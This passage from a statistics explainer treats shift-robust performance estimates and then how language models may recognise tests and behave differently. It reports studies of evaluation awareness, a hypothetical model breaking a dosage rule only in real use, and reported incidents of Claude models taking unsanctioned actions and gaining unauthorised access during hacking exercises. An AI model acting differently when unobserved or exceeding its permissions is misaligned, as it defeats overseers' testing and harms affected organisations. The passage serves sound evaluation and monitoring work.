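Simulations that draw shifts from the hybrid model cannot show whether real shifts resemble it, so Jin and Rothenhäusler tested the methods on three collections of real data. They used the same pairwise design as the psychology study in the previous section, predicting one site's result from another site's data. They compared AIDW and AIHW with two methods that correct only for covariate shift: a doubly robust estimator and stable balancing weights, which are the least variable weights that match the features.

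The first collection was the Pipeline project, which invited laboratories in a way that made large systematic differences between sites unlikely. Both covariate-shift methods had large errors and low coverage, while the new methods had lower errors and reliable coverage. For one hypothesis, AIDW's error was up to 40% lower than the doubly robust estimator's. This understates the improvement, because both errors include sampling noise in the target site's own result. AIDW was sometimes slightly more accurate than AIHW, as expected if little of the shift was systematic.

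The second collection, called KSJ after the initials of the researchers who assembled it, contained the 13 deliberately diversified panels described earlier. AIHW usually had the lowest error here, especially when the mixture rule chose D, but AIDW came surprisingly close. Coverage was often too low for the doubly robust intervals, near 95% for the balancing-weight intervals, and at least 95% on every panel for AIDW and AIHW.

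Jin and Rothenhäusler also drew quantile plots for five representative pairs of panels. After they corrected for the features in D, the remaining differences were approximately normal. This supports the hybrid model, but the test was not demanding, because the mixture rule had already assigned the features with the largest differences to D, and the rest were likely to look closer to normal.

The third collection was a harder test. It used US census data, with each state as a site, to predict the share of people with incomes above $50,000. Nobody designed the states to be similar or different, and Jin and Rothenhäusler did not expect any of the models to be exactly right. AIDW and AIHW again had lower errors than the covariate-shift methods. The improvement was largest for pairs of states with very different features, and was substantial when the target was Missouri, North Carolina or Tennessee.

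Weighting whole datasets also worked better in an earlier experiment on data from the same source. Jeong and Rothenhäusler predicted incomes in other states from Californian data, then added more and more data from Puerto Rico. With equal weights or individual importance weights, the extra data worsened predictions for Washington from the start and for Texas eventually. When they gave each dataset one weight, based on how well its mix of about 500 occupations matched the target state's, the error stayed low. For Washington, Puerto Rico's weight was close to zero.

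The intervals were much less successful than the point estimates. Those from AIDW and AIHW covered the census results far more often than the covariate-shift intervals, but still too rarely for several states, including California, New York and Tennessee. The state samples are large, so sampling error contributes little and coverage depends almost entirely on δ_dist². Jin and Rothenhäusler suggest that the shifts relevant to income may be larger than those in the features. If so, this is a real-data example of the failure described at the start of this section, in which the shift inflates the error in the quantity of interest more than it inflates the differences used to measure the shift.

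They propose a sensitivity analysis that uses a larger δ_dist² for the outcome than for the features. At the clinic, doubling the outcome's δ_dist² would widen the interval from 74.5 ± 5.0 to 74.5 ± 6.4, and quadrupling it would give 74.5 ± 8.7. The clinic cannot determine the right multiple from features alone, but it could estimate one from past periods or other sites where it has both features and labels. Without such records, it can report how large the multiple would have to be to change its decision, or use worst-case bounds that do not assume a random shift.

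## Bounds that hold when only some methods are right

If the clinic has no reason to believe that its messages drifted at random, it can still bound the possible error. It can assume a maximum size for the shift and compute the worst effect a shift within that limit could have. It can also combine intervals from several methods using a rule that works even if some of the methods are wrong, though weaker assumptions usually produce wider intervals.

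### Worst-case bounds

Analysts often measure the size of a shift by its Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(P ‖ P′) = Σ P(d) × log(P(d) / P′(d))

The sum is over all possible cases d, and the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical. The analyst chooses a radius ρ, assumes that the divergence is at most ρ, and reports an interval that is valid for every target distribution within that radius.

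Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann work out the case of a normal variable with a variance of 1. Moving its mean by m takes a divergence of at least m²/2, so a shift of size ρ can move the mean by up to √(2ρ). The 95% interval becomes

sample mean ± (1.96/√n + √(2ρ))

When ρ is 0.02, the second term is 0.2. Increasing the number of cases from 1,600 to 160,000 cuts the first term from 0.049 to 0.005 but doesn't change the second.

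For an accuracy, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the probability of any event to √(ρ/2). A ρ of 0.02 therefore allows a change of 10 points, and a score of 82% could mean anything from 72% to 92%. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use an exact bound that is somewhat tighter. Accuracy in deployment can be any q for which

q × log(q / 0.82) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / 0.18) ≤ ρ

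When ρ is 0.02, q is between 73.9% and 89.2%. To include sampling error, we can apply the same bound to the ends of the usual interval, 80.1% and 83.9%, which gives a wider range of 71.7% to 90.8%.

Worst-case bounds can be very wide, as in the psychology replications. The earlier random shift with 400 cells typically changed accuracy by about one percentage point, but the worst shift with the same divergence (about 0.14) would lower it from 82% to 59%.

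These bounds don't cover shifts in which deployment contains a kind of case that the evaluation data lack. The divergence is then infinite, so no choice of ρ allows for the dictated messages. The clinic can use a simpler bound if it knows that 30% of messages are dictated and that the model is still right on 82% of the rest. Accuracy on dictated messages must be between 0% and 100%, so overall accuracy is between 57.4% and 87.4%. The true overall accuracy in that example was 69.4%.

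### How large a shift to allow for

Cauchois and colleagues' guarantee holds if ρ is at least as large as the actual shift. They call the choice of ρ a longstanding problem and describe their own way of estimating it as heuristic.

Gupta and Rothenhäusler (2021), in *The s-value*, instead compute the smallest shift that would overturn a conclusion. Their s-value is

s = exp(−smallest divergence that overturns the conclusion)

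Values of s near 1 mean a tiny shift is enough to overturn the conclusion, and values near 0 mean the conclusion is stable. If the conclusion is that a quantity Z has a positive mean, s is the minimum of E[exp(λZ)] over all real λ. For a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this is exp(−μ² / 2σ²).

Suppose the clinic concludes that accuracy is above 75%. Then Z is 0.25 for a right answer and −0.75 for a wrong one. A divergence of 0.015 is enough to bring accuracy down to 75%, so s is 0.985. Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating s-values above 0.6 as a sign of instability, but they expect analysts to use them mainly to rank conclusions. Ranking is more useful here because a threshold of 0.6 would flag any claim that accuracy exceeds a given level, if that level is 36% or higher.

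A directional s-value allows only one chosen feature to shift and keeps the distribution of everything else given that feature fixed. The share of short messages would have to rise from 20% to 48% to lower accuracy to 75% through message length alone. That shift has a divergence of 0.196, so the directional s-value is 0.82. For the claim that accuracy is above 60%, the directional s-value is zero, because the model would be right 62% of the time even if every message were short.

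Gupta and Rothenhäusler applied directional s-values to an American job programme that had raised participants' average yearly earnings by an estimated $820, with a standard error of $492. A shift in just one of age, education or earlier earnings could reverse the sign of the effect. When they split the participants into two groups with different characteristics, the estimated effect was a gain of $1,637 in one and a loss of $848 in the other, each with a standard error of about $660.

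An s-value is easier to interpret when compared with shifts between real populations. In *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts*, Spini (2021) computes the smallest covariate shift that would overturn a finding and compares it with differences between the people studied and those a policy might reach next. He applies this to an Oregon experiment that offered low-income people health insurance by lottery. The participants were older, less healthy and more often White than the national average. Of the effects he considered, the one on outpatient visits was the most robust.

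Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann similarly recommend measuring the divergence between real surveys, experimental batches or countries. The clinic could compare its sites, where the largest difference in accuracy, 84% against 75%, corresponds to a divergence of 0.027 in right and wrong answers. Using this as ρ gives a lower bound of 72.5% for the 82% score, before sampling error. This assumes that deployment differs from the archive no more than the sites differ from each other. A divergence measured on only a few input features would be too small, because it leaves out shifts in everything else.

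An analyst can keep ρ small by using it only for the part of the shift that they can't measure. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) proposes estimating the covariate shift from data and applying a worst-case bound to the conditional shift alone. At the clinic, the change in message length has a divergence of 0.22. A worst-case bound for a shift of that size allows accuracy as low as 53%, but reweighting shows that the change in length lowers it only to 74.5%. If the clinic reweights first and then allows a ρ of 0.005 for conditional shift, the lower bound is 70.1%, again before sampling error.

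### Combining intervals from several methods

An analyst with several methods can make an assumption about how many of them are right instead of assuming a limit on the shift. Suppose the clinic has three 95% intervals for accuracy in deployment: 74–82% from reweighting, 77–88% from model confidence, and 60–73% from patients' later medical records. A 95% interval is valid if it contains the true value at least 95% of the time.

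#### If all the intervals are valid

The true accuracy should then lie in all three intervals, so the clinic could report their intersection. Each 95% interval can miss the true accuracy 5% of the time, so at least one of the three can miss it up to 15% of the time. For 95% coverage overall, each interval needs a level of 1 − 0.05/3, or 98.3%. If the errors are normal, the intervals widen to 73.1–82.9%, 75.8–89.2% and 58.6–74.4%.

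The last two intervals still don't overlap, so the intersection is empty. This would happen at most 5% of the time if all three intervals were valid, so the empty intersection is evidence that at least one assumption is false. It doesn't show which one. A conditional shift could have biased both the reweighting and confidence estimates, or the medical records could be incomplete.

An intersection can also look precise because the methods disagree. If the clinic used only the 97.5% intervals from reweighting and the medical records, it would report 73.4–73.9%, which is half a point wide because the two intervals barely overlap. Calibrated intervals, by contrast, widen as estimates move apart.

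A majority vote is less fragile. *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* (Gasparin and Ramdas, 2024) keeps every value that lies in more than half of the intervals. For the clinic's original intervals, this gives 77–82%, where the reweighting and confidence-based intervals overlap.

If every interval has an error rate of at most α, the majority vote has an error rate of at most 2α, however the methods' errors are related. Let M be the fraction of intervals that miss the true value. The average of M is at most α, and the vote fails only if M is at least 1/2. Because M is never negative, this happens with probability at most 2α.

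For an odd number K of intervals, the limit is slightly lower, at 2αK / (K + 1), or 7.5% for three 95% intervals. With three intervals, the error rate can reach this limit if, whenever any interval misses, exactly two do. If each of the three possible pairs misses together 2.5% of the time, each interval misses 5% of the time, but the vote misses 7.5% of the time. With independent errors, the vote would miss only 0.7% of the time. To guarantee 95% coverage, the clinic can use 96.7% intervals, which give a vote of 76.5–82.3%.

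Gasparin and Ramdas also prove that the set produced by a majority vote over intervals is never wider than the widest interval. That set can occasionally be empty or consist of separate pieces. Analysts can give some methods more weight, but they must set the weights before seeing the intervals.

#### If some of the intervals are invalid

If one of three intervals always misses, the vote succeeds only when both of the others contain the true value. With 95% intervals, the error rate can then reach 10%. The clinic can restore 95% coverage by using 97.5% intervals, and the vote then gives two ranges, 73.4–73.9% and 76.2–82.6%. This coverage holds whichever interval is invalid, but not if two are invalid. If only the medical records are right, the true accuracy is probably below 74%, and most of the reported range is too high.

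The union protects against this because it contains every value that lies in at least one interval, so it has 95% coverage if any one of the three is valid. The clinic doesn't need to raise the confidence level of the intervals or know which one to trust. It would report 60–88%, which includes the small gap between 73% and 74%.

Economists and epidemiologists use a similar method for instrumental variables, which affect a treatment and influence the outcome only through it. *Two Robust Tools for Inference about Causal Effects with Invalid Instruments* (2020) assumes a limit on how many instruments are invalid. It computes an interval for each set of instruments that could remain after removing the invalid ones, then takes the union.

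The union can be very wide even when most of the instruments are valid. *Identification and Inference with Invalid Instruments* (2024) compares several methods on an example with ten genetic variants as instruments. Many of the estimates were close to 0.40, but the union interval that assumed at least six valid instruments ran from −0.80 to 1.27, the widest of those compared.

Dropping the instruments that look invalid gives narrower intervals, but methods can disagree about which to drop. In the same example, one method rejected two variants and another rejected only one of them. Guo (2021) shows in *Causal Inference with Invalid Instruments* that intervals can have too little coverage when researchers use the same data to select the instruments and compute the intervals. The clinic would run the same risk if it dropped the medical records because they disagreed with the other two methods.

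*Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models* (2018) recommends another response to contradictory assumptions, which is to relax them just enough to remove the contradiction, in every possible way, and report the range of resulting estimates. With two instruments, the range runs from one instrument's estimate to the other's. If the clinic did the same with reweighting and the medical records, it would report 66.5% to 78%, the midpoints of their intervals. This range doesn't include sampling error.

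The table compares intervals for the clinic, each with at least 95% coverage if its assumption holds. The first three use only the score of 82% on 1,600 messages, except that the second also uses the five known averages. The rest combine the three methods.

| Interval | What has to be true | Result | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual interval | No shift | 80.1–83.9% | 4 |
| Calibrated with known averages | The shift is random | 76–88% | 11 |
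| Worst case with ρ = 0.02 | The divergence is at most 0.02 | 71.7–90.8% | 19 |
| Intersection | All three methods are valid | Empty | None |
| Majority vote, 96.7% intervals | All three methods are valid | 76.5–82.3% | 6 |
| Majority vote, 97.5% intervals | At least two methods are valid | 73.4–82.6%, with a gap | 9 |
| Union | At least one method is valid | 60–88% | 28 |

### Weighting methods by tests of their assumptions

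A union treats a method that has failed every check the same as one with good evidence behind it. *Robust Weighted Triangulation of Causal Effects Under Model Uncertainty* (Bhattacharya, Ocelli and Westling, 2026) uses evidence about the candidate models to combine their estimates of a causal effect. Unlike evidence factors, which combine tests of a hypothesis, this method estimates the size of the effect. It also doesn't require most of the candidate models to be right.

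Suppose the clinic wants to know how its new intake form affects accuracy, and has three candidate sets of features to adjust for. It also sent some patients a reminder to use the form. If an adjustment set is adequate, the reminder should tell us nothing more about accuracy once we know whether a patient used the form and what the adjusted features are. A remaining association is evidence against that set. The procedure is:

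1. For each candidate model k, estimate the effect ψₖ and a test quantity βₖ, which is zero if the model's testable implication holds.
2. Give each model a weight proportional to exp(−(βₖ/a)²), where the bandwidth a sets how strictly to penalize a failed test.
3. Divide the weights by their sum and take the weighted average of the effects.
4. Compute a standard error that allows for uncertainty in both the effects and the weights.

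Bhattacharya and colleagues use a = n^(−1/3), which is 0.1 for 1,000 messages. Suppose the estimated effects on accuracy are −2, −6 and −7 points, with test quantities of 0.02, 0.20 and 0.25. The weights are then 97.9%, 1.9% and 0.2%. The combined estimate is −2.1 points, whereas a majority vote might well have favoured the two larger effects.

The weighted average has a limited bias because correct models contribute no error. Let B be the largest error of any candidate and D the total weight of the correct models divided by that of the incorrect ones. The bias is then at most B / (1 + D). If at least one model is both correct and testable, and every incorrect model has a test quantity of at least ε in absolute value,

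D ≥ exp(ε²/a²) / (number of incorrect models)

With two incorrect models, a bandwidth of 0.1 and an ε of 0.2, 1 + D is at least 28. If the largest error is 7 points, the bias is then at most 0.25 points. But if ε is only 0.05, the bound rises to 4.3 points, because the tests can barely separate the correct model from the others.

The tests assume that the analyst knows the order in which the variables arise and has a variable, like the reminder, that affects the treatment. The treatment must in turn affect the outcome. The method also assumes faithfulness, which means that when two variables are unrelated in the data, the causal structure is the reason, not two effects that happen to cancel. Bhattacharya and colleagues acknowledge that near-cancellations, which make ε small, can be fairly common.

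The first simulation used three overlapping adjustment sets, of which only the smallest was correct. The other two included variables that create a false association when an analyst adjusts for them. ε was 0.71 in one setting and 0.36 in a harder one. The harder setting needed more data, but with 5,000 cases the 95% intervals had 95% coverage in both settings.

A second simulation combined three strategies: adjusting for common causes, tracing the effect through an intermediate variable, and using an instrument. With 5,000 cases, coverage was 96% when the last two strategies were correct and 93% when only the intermediate-variable strategy was. Shrinking the bandwidth too slowly as the sample grew left too much bias, while shrinking it too quickly made the estimates more variable.

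They then applied the three strategies to the Framingham Heart Study, to estimate how above-average blood glucose affects the risk of coronary heart disease. They deliberately adjusted only for sex, which made the common-causes strategy hard to justify:

| Strategy | Estimated change in risk, in points | 95% interval | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust for common causes | 8.6 | 4.8 to 11.5 | 45% |
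| Intermediate variable (hypertension) | 1.1 | 0.6 to 1.6 | 55% |
| Instrument (education) | −312 | −1,470 to 1,109 | About 0% |
| Weighted triangulation | 4.4 | 2.6 to 6.2 | |

Discarding the instrument was correct, since a risk can't change by more than 100 points. The combined estimate is harder to defend. The two remaining intervals don't overlap, so at least one of those strategies is probably wrong, yet both receive substantial weight. If the intermediate-variable strategy is right, the combined interval is too high. When Bhattacharya and colleagues adjusted for more common causes, such as age, that strategy's weight rose and its estimate fell to about 5 points, which suggests that the original 8.6 was too high.

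To weight drift estimates in the same way, the clinic would need to test each method's assumptions. Reweighting assumes that the model is still right on 87% of long messages and 62% of short ones, which the clinic can check with recent labels. With 100 labeled messages of each length, the standard errors would be 3.4 and 4.9 points, so only fairly large changes in accuracy would lower the method's weight.

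### Combining prediction intervals

The intervals so far are for an average, such as accuracy, whereas a prediction interval is for a single new case, such as how many minutes a nurse will spend on the next message. *Optimal Aggregation of Prediction Intervals under Unsupervised Domain Shift*, by Ge, Mukherjee and Fan, combines several methods for building prediction intervals when the evaluation data have labels and the deployment data don't.

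They look for the narrowest combination in two steps. They first choose weights for the candidate methods so that the combined intervals contain every evaluation outcome and have the smallest possible average width over the deployment inputs. They then shrink all the intervals by a common factor until coverage, reweighted to the deployment inputs, falls to 95%.

They combined six candidates on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with an artificial covariate shift, and repeated the experiment 200 times. The combined intervals had an average width of 13.7, compared with 20.5 for a standard reweighted method, and average coverage of 96.4%, compared with 95.4%. In a simulation, they also tested the effect of a poor candidate by making one estimate of the spread overfit more and more. The intervals of a method that used only that estimate widened from 3.1 to 5.0, while the combined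 intervals stayed at about 2.1.

This protects against a bad candidate, but the final step, like reweighting in general, can't handle a conditional shift or new kinds of input. For new kinds of input, Ge and colleagues offer a version that maps each deployment input to an equivalent evaluation input, such as a night-time photograph to its daytime counterpart. The clinic might match dictated messages to typed ones by removing the hesitations, but it would have to assume that nurses spend the same amount of time on both.

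Cauchois and colleagues use worst-case bounds to allow for conditional shift in prediction intervals. To keep 95% coverage under any shift with a divergence of up to 0.02, the clinic would need intervals that contain 98.2% of the evaluation outcomes. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, compare raising the coverage level in this way with adding a fixed margin to the interval's threshold. Both methods need a known limit on the shift. Raising the level can make intervals much too wide when the evaluation data has few extreme cases, and a well-chosen margin may avoid this.

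## Triangulating between tests and real use of language models

A union of intervals is safe only if at least one of the methods is valid. For a language model, a single cause can invalidate every method that relies on tests. If the model behaves differently when it classifies a situation as a test, all the tests measure behaviour that differs from its behaviour in real use, and their results can still agree closely.

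### How a test changes what it measures

Suppose the clinic now uses a language model to draft replies to patients and instructs it never to recommend a dose of medicine. The model always follows this rule in conversations it classifies as tests, but breaks it in 5% of those it classifies as real. It correctly classifies 80% of tests and all real conversations. Its failure rate is therefore 1% in tests (0.2 × 5%) and 5% in use.

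More generally, let t be the share of test conversations that the model takes for tests, and u the share of real conversations that it takes for tests. Let f_T be its failure rate when it takes a conversation for a test, and f_R its failure rate when it doesn't. If nothing else differs between the two settings,

rate in use − rate in tests = (t − u) × (f_R − f_T)

A gap therefore arises only if the model can distinguish the two settings and changes its behavior in response. The first factor, t − u, is the quantity in the classifier bound on total variation. Here, the tested model is the classifier.

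The clinic might run 2,000 scenarios written by staff, 2,000 written by another model and 2,000 role-played conversations, and find 20, 18 and 22 failures. These rates of 1.0%, 0.9% and 1.1% are closer together than sampling error alone would usually make them. Even a calibrated interval, with δ set to its floor of 1, spans only about 0.4% to 1.6%. The true rate of 5% is far outside this interval because a bias shared by all three methods cancels out when their results are compared.

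The bias can also go the other way. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The clinic therefore can't treat the test result as a lower limit on failures in use.

Some evidence suggests that recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. OpenAI reports that test recognition has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend. *Xeno-Interpretability* describes experiments in which explicit reasoning about being in a test could reduce covert actions, and removing that reasoning could increase them. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) covers eight experiments on 37 open models and warns that benchmark-based safety claims can mislead unless they specify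 which kind of awareness they measure. These findings do not give the clinic a value of f_R − f_T for its own rule about doses.

### How well models recognize tests

In 2025, Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from an evaluation or from deployment. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a random evaluation transcript gets a higher "evaluation" score than a random deployment transcript. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best results were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of models working as agents. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that the best model still scored below a simple human baseline.

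EvalDetectBench updated this work in September 2026 with 413 evaluation and 333 deployment transcripts and 12 models as judges. For each judge, the researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to choose the best set of up to five questions from a list of 20. A transcript's score was the share of questions to which the judge answered "evaluation". AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested did best, and all three companies have since released newer ones.

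If the scores follow two normal curves of equal width, t − u is at most 0.38 for an AUROC of 0.76 and at most 0.61 for an AUROC of 0.89. For the clinic's model, where f_R − f_T is five points, the largest possible gaps would be 1.9 and 3.1 points.

AUROC can also reflect differences unrelated to testing. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues had six models judge deployment transcripts from all six. On average, the judges gave Claude Opus transcripts an "evaluation" score of 0.41, GPT transcripts 0.53 and Gemini transcripts 0.60. The model that had produced a transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in scores, when it should have explained none. Researchers who take tests from one model family and real conversations from another could therefore mistake a difference in style for test recognition. Li and colleagues recommend using deployment transcripts from the judge's own family, or adjusting the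 scores when too few of those transcripts are available.

The result also depends on how the question is worded. On a benchmark of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of transcripts as evaluations when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89% when asked about their origin.

Asking a model whether it is being evaluated measures what it can recognize, which may be more than it recognizes unprompted. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues treat the result as an upper bound, but this assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested in this setting. Researchers can avoid relying on the model's answers by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, on its internal activations. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), such probes separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts in six open-weight models, with an AUROC above 0.7 in each. This shows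 that the models' activations contain the information, but not that the models use it.

Developers also count how often a model mentions being in a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares these rates for the language model Beam in safety evaluations and in deployment traffic. The rates were similar except in one evaluation, which tested resistance to jailbreaks. The report cautions that a model's failure to mention a test is not evidence that it is unaware of the test.

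Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 recognised tests at significant rates, and reported that the model did not always say so when it did. Recognising tests more often raises t and therefore the largest possible gap, but it does not measure how much the model's behaviour changes.

### Evaluations built from real traffic

Evaluators can bring t closer to u by building tests from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this:

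1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour, then fix a grading procedure for each kind.
4. Use the rate of each kind as a forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare the rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. To measure test recognition, the researchers showed complete transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each transcript was an evaluation. They also searched the reasoning the model had written during the task for statements that it was in an alignment test.

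| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing unintended goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) | 100% | 1.2% |

By the first measure, t − u is about 0.95 for the traditional tests and almost zero for simulated deployment. The second measure shows that a model's failure to mention a test is weak evidence that it hasn't recognized one. In the reward-hacking tests, GPT-5.2 rarely mentioned an alignment test, but its copies classified every transcript as an evaluation. The copies relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, which may be why they did better than the judges in EvalDetectBench.

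The researchers compared the simulation's forecasts with those from an evaluation made of difficult prompts, which OpenAI had selected because earlier models misbehaved on them. Of 13 comparable rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the direction of change correctly for 12 and the difficult prompts for 7. With so few cases, the 95% interval for 12 out of 13 is wide, from 64% to nearly 100%.

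For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before they looked at the real rates. Simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 than the simplest alternative, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But it did not do better on the average score that the researchers had chosen in advance (p = 0.66). Eleven rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and simulation's forecast was closer for eight of them.

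The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times higher. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own users in the simulator. Call the resulting rate the replay rate. Then

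forecast / actual = (forecast / replay) × (replay / actual)

The first ratio measures drift in the conversations, and the second measures differences between the simulator and the live system. These can cancel, so if the first were 2 and the second 0.5, the forecast would look perfect. In the study, the second ratio caused most of the largest errors. Without it, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5.

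Comparing a forecast failure rate with the rate measured after release is a strong check on drift, but it does little to catch grading errors because the same graders produce both numbers. If they miss half of all failures before and after release, the two rates will match and both will be half the true rate.

Tools make simulation harder because the simulator has to reproduce what a database or a code repository would have returned. In a test on about 120,000 internal coding sessions, another model compared real sessions with simulated ones and judged which session in each pair was real. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% once the simulator had access to code, past tool responses and other records, where 50% would mean that the judge couldn't tell the two apart.

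Outside evaluators usually cannot access private traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers public conversations as a substitute. The main study tested this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to 2.44 with WildChat. Predictions from WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

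### Panels of model judges

A million conversations are too many for people to read, so evaluators use language models to grade them, often several at once. Using several helps only if they make different mistakes, and language models often make the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used two leaderboards, covering 349 and 71 models, to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time. A Google model and a Writer model with no publicly stated connection were both wrong on about 22% of all questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so replacing the judges on a panel with more accurate ones can make the panel's judgments less independent.

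This pattern has been seen before. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong answers to each question, about 23% of them would be expected to pick the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100%, depending on the question.

Correlated errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The best single model was right on 90.5% of questions. A majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, although 98.4% of questions had a correct answer from at least one model. A majority vote of 15 models with independent errors, each right 80% of the time, would be right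 99.6% of the time.

These figures do not apply directly to judges that answer yes or no, because two such judges always give the same answer when both are wrong. The clinic should instead check how often both judges are wrong. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong 1% of the time. If both are wrong 5.5% of the time, the correlation between their errors is (0.055 − 0.01) / 0.09, or 0.5, and a very large panel is worth no more than two independent judges.

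Suppose three judges each miss 20% of the model's dosage errors, and the clinic investigates whenever any of them raises a flag. If the judges err independently, all three would miss only 0.8% of the dosage errors. If a common cause makes them give identical verdicts half the time, they would all miss 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4%, or 13 times as many. To find out which figure is closer to the judges' actual miss rate, the clinic needs conversations that people have checked.

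### Evidence from outside the test environment

An audit of real use avoids test recognition most directly. The clinic draws a random sample of past conversations and has a nurse check them. The model wrote its replies before anyone chose which ones to audit, so the audit can't have affected them. The model may still have taken some real conversations for tests, as the 5.38% in the table suggests. But those conversations are part of real use, so any effect on the replies belongs in the rate the clinic wants to know.

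In a field trial, the clinic would use the model's drafts for a random half of its patients and have nurses check every draft before sending it. If 20 of 400 drafts recommended a dose, the estimate would be 5% ± 2.1 points, which would rule out the 1% rate found in tests. The trial could also measure outcomes that transcripts don't contain, such as how long urgent patients wait. But nurses may be more careful during a trial than afterwards, and a short trial can miss seasonal changes.

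Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. They rarely give a rate, because people report only what they notice and seldom count the uneventful cases. An exception is Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise at the UK AI Security Institute. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%, but the rate applies to an exercise with internet access and without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. Although the harm was real, it occurred during a test, so the report is also not fully independent of the test environment.

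### Zero failures in 3,000 conversations

Suppose the clinic's nurses audit 3,000 conversations and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3,000. The largest rate that would still produce it at least 5% of the time solves

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%

The clinic can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. The short form, 3/n, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The calculation assumes that the 3,000 conversations are independent random draws from all the conversations of interest, and that the auditor recognizes every failure. The bound rises if either assumption is wrong:

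| What is true of the audit | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 0.1% |
| The auditor catches half of all failures | 0.2% |
| The conversations come from 300 patients, and each patient's conversations either all fail or all succeed | 1.0% |
| The sample leaves out 10% of use, such as messages with attachments | 10.1% |

The last row shows the worst case, in which every conversation outside the sample is a failure. Williams and colleagues had to leave out attachments, business accounts and temporary chats, so their rates apply only to the remaining traffic.

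The clinic can measure the auditor's sensitivity by mixing known failures into the sample. If a nurse who doesn't know which failures were planted catches 45 of 50, the sensitivity is at least 78% with 97.5% confidence. Dividing the 97.5% upper bound on the failure rate, 0.123%, by 0.78 gives a corrected upper bound of about 0.16%, with at least 95% confidence overall. This works only if the planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones.

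Anthropic's search for a different set of incidents shows how both assumptions can fail. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking exercises and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems. The search had missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and these contained a fourth case. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, using a filter to select 9.2 million for Claude to review. This scan found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

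Finding all four incidents again is only weak evidence that the scan is sensitive. A scan that catches each incident with probability s would find all four with probability s⁴, which is 5% when s is 0.47. Even if the four are typical of the rest, the scan could still miss half of all such incidents.

An audit of ordinary size cannot rule out very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

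### Would the evidence have revealed a problem?

The same reasoning applies to any search that finds nothing. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a serious problem, and the search never raises a false alarm. If the search would detect the problem 90% of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability from 10% to 1.1%. If the model's recognition that it is being tested cuts the detection rate to 20%, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 8.2%.

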